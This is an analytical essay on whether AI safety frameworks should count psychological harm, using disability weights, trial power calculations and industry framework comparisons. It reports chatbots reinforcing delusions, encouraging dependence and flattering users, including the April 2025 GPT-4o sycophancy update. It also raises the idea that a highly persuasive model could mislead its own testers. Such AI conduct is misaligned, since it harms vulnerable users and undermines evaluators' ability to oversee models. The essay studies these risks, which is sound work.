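Suppose that fifty people die, the number in the American frontier laws, and that each would otherwise have lived another 40 years. That makes 2,000 DALYs. Moderate depression has a weight of about 0.4, so the same loss in depression would be

2,000 / 0.4 = 5,000 person-years,

where a person-year is one person ill for one year. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, that is about 4 extra people in every million who are depressed for a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at "thousands" of deaths. Even 1,000 deaths would equal 100,000 person-years of depression, or 0.008% of users.

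The table gives the weights that the Global Burden of Disease project has used since 2013, next to those from two national surveys. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) questioned 37,318 people for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, and Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) questioned 3,994 for *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*.

| Condition | Global project | Netherlands | Japan |
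|---|---|---|---|
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.060 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.302 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.537 | 0.533 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Moderate anxiety disorder | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.108 |
| Severe anxiety disorder | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.376 |

Post-traumatic stress disorder has no disability weight of its own in the Global Burden of Disease study. In *Applications of the epidemiological modelling outputs for targeted mental health planning*, Charlson, Lee and colleagues (2016) had to use the weights for anxiety to estimate its burden in Syria. Anyone estimating the harm from traumatic footage would have to do the same.

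The Dutch survey also gave loneliness a weight of 0.028, less than the 0.048 it gave moderate annoyance. At 0.028, about 71,000 person-years of loneliness would equal fifty deaths.

### Where the weights come from

Researchers get most of the information by describing two people in everyday language, each with a different health problem, and asking respondents which one is healthier. From many thousands of answers, a statistical model can rank all the conditions and estimate the distances between them. In the Netherlands, people of different ages and levels of education produced almost the same ranking.

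These comparisons can't show how bad any illness is compared with death, so researchers also ask people to choose between two health programmes. One saves 1,000 people from immediate death, and the other prevents a lifelong illness in 1,500 to 10,000 people.

People find this second question very hard. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* surveyed people in four European countries. Raising the number from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose the second programme by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education, and the severity of the illness made little difference. In Japan, the answers stayed around 50% however severe the illness was, as they would if people chose at random.

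Both groups of researchers set these answers aside and took the link with death from the earlier global survey. Haagsma and Charalampous also used that survey's link, without asking the question again. The columns in the table therefore provide separate evidence on how depression compares with back pain, but not on how it compares with death.

Severity ratings also vary with culture. The Japanese respondents rated mental illness as less serious, and injuries as more serious, than the global project does. They rated mild depression as slightly less bad than losing a toe (0.060 against 0.080), whereas in the global weights it is 24 times worse.

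### Checking the 5,000

The figure of 40 lost years per death fits people who die in middle age. It would be higher for an attack on a school and much lower for an attack on a nursing home.

A weight of 0.4 is reasonable for a moderate episode, but many cases are milder. In 2023, about 236 million people worldwide had major depression, which accounted for 47.5 million DALYs, an average weight of about 0.2. At that weight, fifty deaths would equal 10,000 person-years of depression. The figure falls to 6,800 with the European survey's weight for moderate depression, 0.294, and to 2,600 with the Korean weight of 0.756 in *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach*.

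Access to treatment also changes the weight. *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* (Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the average anxiety disorder would have a weight of 0.188 if nobody had treatment and 0.056 if everyone had the best available. The global project based its severity estimates for anxiety everywhere on one Australian survey from 1997, so it probably underestimated the burden in poorer countries, where many chatbot users live.

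Person-years also differ from patient counts. *Treatment-resistant depression and major depression with suicide risk* (Sousa, Gouveia and colleagues, 2022) uses an average of 37.7 weeks for an episode of depression, so 5,000 person-years would be about 6,900 episodes.

The most serious omission from DALYs for depression is suicide, which the global project counts separately from mental illness. When Sousa and colleagues included suicides in their estimate for two severe forms of depression in Portugal, suicides made up almost a quarter of the total. In the example, ten suicides, each with 40 years of life lost, would count as much as 1,000 person-years of depression.

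These choices change the answer roughly fourfold, which is tolerable for a threshold because nobody chose the number of deaths very precisely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without rigorously justifying either figure.

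### Wellbeing and money

Disability weights measure only lost health, so they don't count the humiliation of someone shown in a sexual deepfake unless it leads to an illness. Some economists therefore prefer the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

To compare WELLBYs with deaths, researchers must decide which score is equivalent to being dead. Suppose the fifty people who died would have rated their lives at 7, and that depression lowers a person's score by 2 points. If a score of 0 is equivalent to death, the deaths caused a loss of 14,000 WELLBYs, as much as 7,000 person-years of depression. If a score of 2 is equivalent to death, the loss is 10,000 WELLBYs, as much as 5,000 person-years of depression.

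Researchers compared psychological harm and deaths on the same scale after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. *Effect of Radiological Countermeasures on Subjective Well-Being and Radiation Anxiety* reports that Murakami and colleagues estimated how much happy life the evacuees had lost. The evacuees lost roughly 10 to 100 times as much to psychological distress as to deaths from radiation-induced cancer, so counting only the cancer deaths would have missed most of this harm. The ratio doesn't apply to AI, because radiation doses were low and the evacuees had also been through an earthquake.

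Money seems a convenient scale because frameworks already use it. Sousa and colleagues estimated that the two forms of depression caused 66,300 DALYs in Portugal in 2017 and cost the country €1.1 billion, nearly all of it in lost work, which is about €16,600 per DALY. At that rate, if a euro is worth roughly a dollar, a $100 billion loss would correspond to 6 million DALYs, whereas 1,000 deaths correspond to only 40,000. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would therefore be about 150 times harder to meet through economic losses than through deaths.

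Estimates based on lost work also give little weight to children and pensioners, who don't earn wages, and this is a serious defect for a harm that may fall mainly on teenagers. *Economic and health-related quality of life impacts of posttraumatic stress disorder*, a literature review, found that estimates for post-traumatic stress vary considerably with the cause of the trauma, the health system and the researchers' methods.

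### Why some critics refuse to add

Some critics think no amount of distress can equal a death, whatever the unit of measurement. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. The staff would have to interrupt the broadcast to rescue him immediately. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately however many people are watching, because the viewers' small losses don't add up to something worse than his pain.

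Moderate depression is much worse than missing part of a football match, so the objection is weaker against the 5,000 person-years of depression than against the 71,000 person-years of loneliness. It is strongest when each person is barely affected. For example, a slight shift in mood would push 6.4 million users over the cut-off for depression. At the disability weight for mild depression, they would add 928,000 DALYs, as much as 23,000 deaths, although each would feel only a little worse.

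Critics can also object that DALYs don't reflect how suffering is distributed. Ten people ill for one year count the same as one person ill for ten years. DALYs also don't distinguish between a year of illness, from which someone may recover, and a year lost to early death.

A company that sets one threshold in deaths and another in dollars has already accepted that a lesser harm, such as financial loss, can be as serious as death if there is enough of it. It would need a reason not to accept the same about psychological illness.

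### What a trial would have to detect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot has done as much harm as 1,000 deaths. If 4% of people would be depressed anyway, they need to detect a rise from 4% to 4.008%. In a randomised trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the background rate and d the rise. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p = 0.04 and d = 0.0000833,

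n ≈ 87 million.

The result depends on the inputs, but no plausible inputs make the trial practical. With a background rate of 2.8%, the global project's estimate for major depression in 2023, each group would need about 61 million people. With the average weight of 0.2, the rise would be twice as large and each group would need 22 million. To detect harm equal to fifty deaths, researchers would need 35 billion people in each group, about four times the world's population.

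A trial with 10,000 people in each group, much larger than any of the chatbot trials so far, could reliably detect a rise of about 0.8 percentage points. A rise of that size across 1.2 billion users for a year would do as much harm as more than 90,000 deaths.

Even if the same trial found no difference, its margin of error would include harm equal to about 65,000 deaths or an equally large benefit. A critic could still claim that the chatbot had caused harm many times above the threshold, and the company could claim that it had improved public health.

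A company with 1.2 billion users could, in principle, give two versions of its model to 87 million people each, but it would then have to find out who was depressed. If people in one group were even slightly more willing to answer a questionnaire honestly, the error could easily exceed 0.008 percentage points, and adding more people would not remove it. The trial would also not show how either version compares with using no chatbot.

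The harm would be easier to detect if it were concentrated in a small group. Suppose all 100,000 extra cases occur among the most vulnerable 1% of users, of whom 20% would be depressed anyway. Their rate of depression would rise by 0.83 percentage points, and a trial would need about 36,000 people in each half to detect the increase. That would be expensive but possible, provided researchers knew whom to recruit and could do so ethically.

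### Causes, questionnaires and benefits

Without such a trial, researchers might compare users with non-users and apply the formula that Sousa and colleagues used for suicide:

share attributable = p(R − 1) / [p(R − 1) + 1].

Here p is the share of people with the risk factor, and R is how many times as likely they are to suffer the outcome as people without it. About 6.8% of Portuguese adults had major depression in a year, and Sousa and colleagues assumed they were 19.9 times as likely as other people to die by suicide. With these values, the formula attributes 56% of suicides to depression.

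If half of all adults use chatbots and users are 5% more likely to be depressed, the formula attributes 2.4% of all depression to chatbots, or 24,000 cases in a country with a million depressed people. It gives the same figure even if users are more likely to be depressed only because depressed people turn to chatbots, in which case chatbots caused none of those cases.

Dividing responsibility between companies is another problem. Kasirzadeh criticises Anthropic's first policy for counting only devastation that a single model directly causes, because several models might together cause devastation that none would cause alone. If five companies' chatbots each added 30,000 person-years of depression, the total would exceed the equivalent of 1,000 deaths, but no single company would have reached that level.

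Most of the evidence also depends on what people say about themselves. The global project made 22 corrections, 12 of them new in the latest edition, for differences such as the questionnaire used, the period people had to remember and whether the interviewer had clinical training. Its plausible range for the share of people with major depression still ran from 2.3% to 3.5%. That range is 140 times as wide as the rise that equals 1,000 deaths, so national health statistics can't be used to detect a harm of this size.

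Benefits complicate the calculation further, because a trial measures only the average difference between groups. If a chatbot made 100,000 people depressed and helped another 100,000 recover, the trial would show no effect. The possible benefits are also large compared with the threshold. Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues estimated that treatment for everyone could remove 71% of the world's burden of anxiety disorders. If chatbots achieved a hundredth of that, they would avert about 390,000 DALYs, nearly as many as 10,000 deaths cause. A company that subtracted benefits from harms might never reach its threshold, so a framework would have to specify whether companies may subtract them.

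### Who has the data, and when

To study how chatbot use affects mental illness, researchers need to link AI companies' records of who uses their chatbots, for how long and what they talk about with hospital records of which of those people become ill. Few users would want a technology company to see their psychiatric notes or a hospital to read their private conversations.

A company can publish totals, as OpenAI did for signs of psychosis and suicidal intent, but it chooses what counts as a sign, which weeks to report and whether to report again. Outsiders can't check the totals without access to the conversations. The company has a commercial interest in a low figure, and Kasirzadeh warns more generally that companies could argue for convenient thresholds to avoid stricter rules.

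Before releasing a model, a company can test it on volunteers for a few weeks, but it can't find out what a year of daily use will do. ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 remained the default for seven weeks, less than a fifth of the length of an average episode of depression. By the time researchers had followed users for a year, the company would probably have replaced the model and could argue that the results no longer applied.

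### Are weapons easier to measure?

Nobody can observe an AI-assisted epidemic before a model's release either. Evaluators use proxies, such as the model's answers to biology questions, and then judge how much more likely the model makes an attack. Kasirzadeh notes that tests in which experts try to get a model to behave dangerously depend on the experts' skill and creativity, and that passing them doesn't guarantee safety.

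Claims about rare attacks can be just as difficult to refute as claims about depression. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. But it would take about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such attack, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence against the claim.

The proxies for weapons and hacking are better, however. A model either completes a hacking challenge or fails, whereas the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress often disagreed with each other. The link between the proxy and actual harm is also less uncertain. A pathogen's ability to spread and kill doesn't depend on what its victims think of it, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will make and release it. People are already exposed to chatbots, but researchers don't know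 how much illness a bad reply causes.

Psychological harm is easier to study than an epidemic in one respect, because researchers can run experiments on ordinary users that would be unethical with a disease. In several trials, they have varied a chatbot's warmth or agreeableness to see how people respond.

Kasirzadeh suggests that companies consider a precautionary rule for their more dangerous models, requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If safety meant causing depression equivalent to fewer than 1,000 deaths, no developer could show that a popular chatbot met the standard, even if the chatbot were harmless.

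## What are the arguments for and against counting it?

Researchers at the University of York have made the most complete case for treating psychological harm as a safety issue. Their argument works well for AI products in general, but a company could accept all of it and still leave psychological harm out of its frontier framework. Opponents reply that a framework works only if its list of dangers stays short. This reply is convincing for traumatic content but much less so for manipulation.

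### The York argument

Fearnley and colleagues note that safety engineering became a specialist field between the 1950s and the 1980s, in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Machines then followed fixed rules, did one job and had few links to other systems, so engineers focused on physical damage, which was also easy to count and politically uncontroversial. Engineers now also consider pollution and ecological damage. They study pilots' mental overload too, but mostly because an overloaded pilot may crash.

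This history is slightly oversimplified, because older technology could already harm minds on a large scale. After the Fukushima accident, evacuees lost far more happy life to distress than to radiation-induced cancer. Engineers left that harm out anyway, so the omission is harder to blame on the limits of old machines. If anything, this strengthens the case for counting psychological harm now.

The York group then argue that AI can injure minds directly. They cite a 2023 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. They also cite a lawsuit in which a mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which the company denies. The test did not measure whether anyone fell ill, and the lawsuit is an allegation, but clinical cases published since then make it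 plausible that chatbots worsen some delusions. This evidence is enough to support the claim that AI can injure minds, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Some of the other examples are a problem for the argument. Fearnley and colleagues include people whom faulty AI systems wrongly accused of owing money or helped get arrested. Those people surely suffered, but almost any failure upsets somebody. A biased hiring system distresses the applicants it rejects, so discrimination could be counted as psychological harm even though the York group want to exclude it.

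They cite the regulation of social media as a precedent. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended 16 new or modified offences for online communication and described psychological harm as their common denominator. American states had enacted at least 50 bills to protect children online by the time the York group wrote. These laws show that legislators can act on psychological harm, but not that they had good evidence for doing so. Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media does. The laws also regulate services that people already use, so they are a weak precedent for holding back a new technology.

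To show that existing methods can handle psychological harm, the York group draw a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. An unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add measures that could prevent the event and others that could limit the damage. In the York example, the event is toxic output from a chatbot. Poor monitoring by the developer could cause it, and testers could help prevent it by trying to provoke such output before release. The consequences are major or minor psychological harm, which the company could reduce by limiting how much people use the chatbot.

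The diagram organises the problem but doesn't estimate the harm's likelihood or severity, both of which a risk assessment needs. The diagram also needs a central event. Gemini's message telling a user to die clearly qualifies, but emotional reliance may build up over hundreds of replies that would each look harmless to a tester.

The York group excludes systemic harms because they are slow and hard to find in a model's outputs. The same reasons would exclude a slight rise in depression among a billion users. The group's argument therefore applies much better to a chatbot that abuses a user than to slow harm across a population, which may be the larger danger.

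### Is the bar for harm too low?

The York definition of harm could work in a framework about catastrophes, even though it includes passing frustration. Engineers could still accept small risks, and a frontier framework would ignore anything below its threshold for severe harm.

The low bar would therefore not harm a framework, but it would not help much either. The difficult decision is how much suffering is unacceptable, and the York group suggest no figure.

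### From safe products to catastrophes

Safety engineering deals with every unacceptable risk, down to a single injury, whereas a frontier framework selects a few risks for special treatment. OpenAI could address most of the York argument through its ordinary tests, which have covered emotional reliance since October 2025.

The York approach even gives some support to rules for products. Fearnley and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, including its users, and think nobody can judge it from one component. Frontier frameworks mostly assess models, but the same model might be harmless in a tutoring service and harmful in a companion app that sends notifications to lonely people at night.

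An advocate of inclusion therefore also has to show that the harm could be catastrophic in scale and that ordinary testing is too weak to prevent it. The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework helps with scale, because it doesn't rule out psychiatric injuries. If thousands of people became psychotic because of a chatbot, OpenAI would need a reason not to count those cases.

The evidence on ordinary testing is mixed. OpenAI discovered how badly its August 2025 model handled psychosis and mania only after releasing it, but now tests for this before release. It went much further on cybersecurity, pausing some training in 2026 and introducing security requirements that it says caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI has not published a score on emotional reliance that would require a similar delay.

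### The dispute over OpenAI's decision

Much of the public argument has been about persuasion, because OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions at the time. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to some people, such as children and those in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems approached them.

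Radsch's point is a good reason to protect children, but age limits and product rules may do that better than a threshold that counts victims in thousands. Bogen's point is more relevant to frameworks, since a limit does little good if a company can remove it before its models reach it. Her worry partly fits OpenAI's decision, because the company's recent models were only one rating below the level of persuasion that would have blocked a release, although that level required much greater influence.

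A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that he thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk was difficult to test before release and less clearly defined than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Experiments have since weakened the objection about testing, because researchers can now measure how far a model changes opinions, although they still can't say how much harm would follow.

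OpenAI has also brought manipulation back into its rules through a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026. It covers harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements, serving as its official framework under California's law and as a public summary of its procedures under the European code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI can evidently assess manipulation without abandoning its short list, which weakens the claim that including manipulation would be unworkable. However, this also gives OpenAI a reason to argue that the short list can stay as it is.

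Clinicians have contributed more to changes in ChatGPT than to the debate over whether safety frameworks should count psychological harm. Østergaard and Morrin's group have collected cases of delusions among chatbot users, but they don't treat these cases as proof that chatbots caused the delusions. Their findings are a good reason to track the harm but would be a weak basis for stopping a model's release.

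### Why keep the list short?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, makes the case for narrow frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It argues that sorting risks by severity lets a company focus on those that could do the most damage, as nuclear and financial firms do. On this view, companies can manage most risks through their normal processes, while a few need advance testing and a credible threat to stop development.

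Senior staff have limited attention. If those who review biological weapons risks also had to settle every dispute about an overfriendly chatbot, they might do both jobs badly. Companies would also get used to making exceptions if they crossed a threshold all the time. But how serious these problems are depends on what a company adds to its framework. OpenAI already employs people to test for emotional reliance, and sending one more result to its Safety Advisory Group would take little time away from reviewing biological risks.

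The Frontier Model Forum also points out that countries generally agree about the dangers that frameworks cover, while culture may affect how people see other risks from AI. Survey results partly support this. Japanese respondents gave mild depression less than half the weight that Dutch respondents did, but the two groups gave severe depression almost the same weight. Cultural disagreement is therefore a better argument against counting mild distress than against counting serious illness.

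The Forum cites a definition from FEMA, the American emergency agency, that is broader than the Forum's own argument. FEMA's definition of a catastrophic incident includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "national morale", so it covers more than deaths and physical damage.

### Can "safety" come to mean everything?

A related worry is that the word "safety" will lose its specific meaning. After governments signed a declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that they had stretched safety beyond "threats to life and limb" to include human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well as injuries. Fearnley and colleagues quote both men to explain why they exclude systemic harms.

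Neither complaint was mainly about mental illness, which is much closer to a physical injury than a development goal is. Albergotti's comparison may even support counting psychological harm, because workplace safety already covers mental health in some countries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, expects employers to assess the risk of work-related stress.

The objection is stronger against the York definition than against a limited one. If any distress counted, campaigners could describe almost every political or economic grievance as a safety problem. A framework that counted only suicide, psychosis and other serious illness would be much harder to stretch in this way, but would miss most loneliness and humiliation.

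### Does slow harm leave time to respond?

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a practical reason to concentrate on sudden or irreversible harm is that developers may get no adequate warning and have no time to react. A company has less need to prevent mistakes that it can correct before they do much damage.

Chatbots are easier to correct than an epidemic, which would continue after a company withdrew the model that helped start it. OpenAI's October 2025 update cut the share of replies that broke its mental-health rules by 65–80%, depending on the subject, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI made the change seven weeks after releasing the previous default model.

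But a company can correct only what it notices. Suppose a new model makes one in every 10,000 of its 1.2 billion users moderately depressed, and that they recover as soon as the company fixes it. That is 120,000 people at any time. If a death is equivalent to 100 person-years of moderate depression, the damage depends on how long the problem lasts:

120,000 × 7/52 years ≈ 16,000 person-years, equivalent to about 160 deaths

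120,000 × 5 years = 600,000 person-years, equivalent to 6,000 deaths

The harm would stay well below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths if the delay were seven weeks, but not if it were five years. A five-year delay is conceivable, since researchers are still arguing about Facebook's effects after two decades. Society has more time to respond to slow harm, but it may get no more warning than it does of sudden harm.

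### Mowshowitz's reply and Google's compromise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that companies can leave a harm out of their frameworks if they can deal with it after it starts. He thinks extreme persuasion could prevent that response, because people under its influence might not want to stop it. A model that could persuade almost anyone of anything could also persuade its testers that it was not very persuasive, and might be able to do the same to other AI systems. He thinks OpenAI treats persuasion as "mundane and reversible" when it may not stay that way.

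His reasoning is sound for a sufficiently powerful model, but no experiment has found a model that powerful. The effects of a political conversation mostly faded within months, and a covert chatbot hardly changed its users' opinions in eight weeks. Some evidence supports a mild version of the mechanism he describes. People whom an AI had misled about conspiracy theories trusted AI more afterwards, and users often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them too readily, so neither group would be likely to demand a correction.

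Mowshowitz also argues that the purpose of a framework is to track dangers long before they arrive. This is persuasive, because an occasional test is a small burden compared with discovering the ability after release. But he worries about people losing the power to object, and those who have lost it may feel content, so his argument supports a threshold for manipulation but gives little reason to count distress.

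Google takes a position between Mowshowitz and OpenAI. It has a threshold for manipulation, but argues against costly security because the harm is slower and society has defences. Google lets speed affect how much protection a model needs, while OpenAI makes it a condition for tracking the danger at all. Google's approach is more sensible because harm that builds slowly can still be disastrous, but it relies heavily on social defences, which work only when they reach people.

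### Would product rules work better?

Companies and legislators can instead address everyday harm through the product. OpenAI has taken or announced several measures that don't require proof that thousands of people are ill. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it has expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. In February 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

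Consumer law and chatbot laws are better suited to psychological harm than a frontier safety framework because they can be applied more selectively. Under them, a regulator can act over harm to a single child, require gradual improvement, and treat a companion app more strictly than a spreadsheet assistant. A framework's strongest measure is to withhold a model from everyone, including the people it helps.

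Product rules have gaps, however. Many American chatbot laws focus on children, and lawsuits come after the injury. The rules also apply to each service separately, so a fault in one popular model could reach dozens of apps before regulators had dealt with the first. This is a reason to test the model before release, though not necessarily under the same rules used for biological weapons risks.

### Would companies be policing speech and belief?

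A company that limits psychological harm has to judge which influences are bad for people. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to leave a strict religious community. The person's parents may call that manipulation, while the person may consider leaving the best decision of their life. Distress is also a poor measure of harm, because a truthful report of a massacre can upset readers more than a lie. If a company held back every model that was good at changing minds or describing horrors, it would also restrict campaigners, teachers and journalists.

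A simple limit on persuasiveness would count beneficial persuasion as a danger too. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

Defining manipulation by its methods avoids some of the problem. A company can forbid invented deadlines and false promises without deciding which religion or party is right. But applying a list of tactics still requires judgement, because an appeal to fear may be manipulative in a sales pitch and proper in a warning about smoking.

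British law restricts harmful speech more carefully than a capability threshold could. As Fearnley and colleagues explain, the Online Safety Act's false communications offence applies only if someone sends a message they know to be false, intends it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm, and has no reasonable excuse. A company can't take users' knowledge or intentions into account when it applies a capability threshold, because it does so before they have written anything.

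The objection has less force against rules on emotional reliance. A company that stops its chatbot from begging a lonely user to stay is changing its own product's behaviour without restricting anyone's speech. The greater risk is to privacy, because a company has to analyse intimate conversations to detect distress. But companies would still analyse conversations and make judgements about speech if frameworks left out psychological harm. OpenAI, for example, already forbids political manipulation and monitors for misuse. A published threshold might at least let outsiders see what standard it applies.

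### Applying the industry's tests to each harm

OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet all five of its criteria. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. These correspond to four of OpenAI's criteria, but the Forum doesn't require the danger to be measurable, and its figure for economic damage is tens of billions of dollars rather than OpenAI's hundreds of billions. The table combines the two lists.

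| Test | Manipulation | Emotional reliance | Harassment | Traumatic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible or credible | Passes | Passes, on weak evidence | Passes | Doubtful |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Partly | Fails as written | Partly | Fails |
| Severe | Possible | Possible, if psychiatric illness counts | Possible, if psychiatric illness counts | Fails on present evidence |
| New | Probably passes | Depends on the baseline | Mostly fails | Fails |
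| Fast or irreversible | Disputed | Mostly fails | Passes | Passes |

**Manipulation** comes closest to passing. The easiest route to severe harm to picture is fraud. If AI-run scams took $10,000 from each victim, 2 million victims would lose $20 billion, enough to meet the Forum's test. Meeting OpenAI's would take about 20 million victims. Fraudsters don't need AI, but in 2021, the year OpenAI gives as an example of a baseline, they could not have held millions of fluent conversations so cheaply. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works, though only at low stakes. The main doubt is whether the harm can be reversed, since political opinions tend to drift back, although fraud victims usually don't recover their savings.

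**Emotional reliance** fails OpenAI's measurability criterion because the criterion requires tests of capability, and OpenAI's test measures a tendency. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, the test checks whether replies break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. The failure reflects a criterion designed for weapons more than the size of the harm. Whether the harm is new depends on the baseline. No chatbot had a billion users in 2021, but a new frontier model may add little to the attachment that last year's model already encouraged. The harm is usually slow, and a company can retrain the model, though it can't reverse a suicide. Severity is the largest unknown, since trials have found attachment without detecting damage to general mental health.

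**Harassment** does better on speed, because victims feel it immediately and copies of a sexual deepfake are hard to erase. Testers can also check whether a model will help with it. OpenAI reported that the share of replies that met its rules on threatening harassment rose only from 65% to 71% between August and October 2025, while its score for emotional reliance almost doubled. Such scores don't measure how many people would suffer or how badly. Harassment fails most clearly on novelty, since much weaker models can already turn someone's photograph into a fake nude. An AI agent that sent thousands of victims personal messages for months might pass, but the surveys of victims don't show that this is happening.

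The case for counting **traumatic content** is the weakest. Anxious language on Twitter took about two days to settle after Hawaii's false missile alert, and hoaxers can already frighten people with real footage and a false caption. No test can yet predict how many viewers of a fabricated attack would develop a lasting illness. Traumatic content does meet OpenAI's fifth criterion, because people would feel the fear at once. But on that criterion alone, a weekend-long scare would qualify, while a depression that develops over a year and then responds to treatment would not.

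## What kind of trigger could work?

A capability threshold can work for manipulation, because testers can measure before release how far a model changes people's minds. It works badly for emotional reliance and delusions, which depend on the chatbot's tone, what it remembers, the product's design and who uses it. For those harms, a company needs to test how the model usually behaves and repeat the test before every update, even one that doesn't make the model more capable.

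### Why a stronger model may be safer

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave each model one of these conversations up to one of the user's messages and asked it to write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

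A threshold based on ability would have singled out GPT-5.4, which is much more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o but reinforced delusions least often. It did so in 15.6% of the relevant tests, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 50.3% for its successor, GPT-4o. But more capable models aren't reliably safer. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 4.5 encouraged a personal relationship in 13.6% of tests and the larger Opus 4.7 in 27.0%. All these rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that had gone wrong.

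Conversation length also mattered. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failures to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The same model may therefore be more dangerous in an app that keeps months of conversation than in one that starts fresh each time.

Proposals for limiting AI still tend to focus on capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. They would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, thinks this amounts to no limits at all. A perplexity threshold could miss psychological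 risks, because a chatbot can become much more flattering without getting better at predicting text.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That happened to ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was meant to make better use of memory and user feedback, among other things. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

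The GPT-4o update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Nobody knows how many people the update harmed, if any.

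The table shows how five kinds of trigger would work, and what each would have done about this update.

| Trigger | Measure | Who measures | Consequence | Result for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | How far a model can change beliefs and behaviour | Developer | Stronger safeguards or a halt | Missed |
| Propensity threshold | How often a model reinforces delusions or encourages dependence | Developer or outside testers | Delay and retraining | Probably caught before release |
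| Reach threshold | Number of users | Company | Risk assessments, audits and access for researchers | Probably missed |
| Incident threshold | Reports of harm after release | Company, regulator or independent body | Investigation, then restriction or withdrawal | Caught after about three days |
| Lower tier | Signs of significant but not severe harm | Developer | Lighter, proportionate safeguards | Depends on what counts as a sign |

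### A capability threshold for manipulation

Google already has a threshold of this kind, but its test is slow because it needs human participants. Software could count the manipulative tactics in a model's replies much faster, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the count doesn't reliably predict whether the manipulation works.

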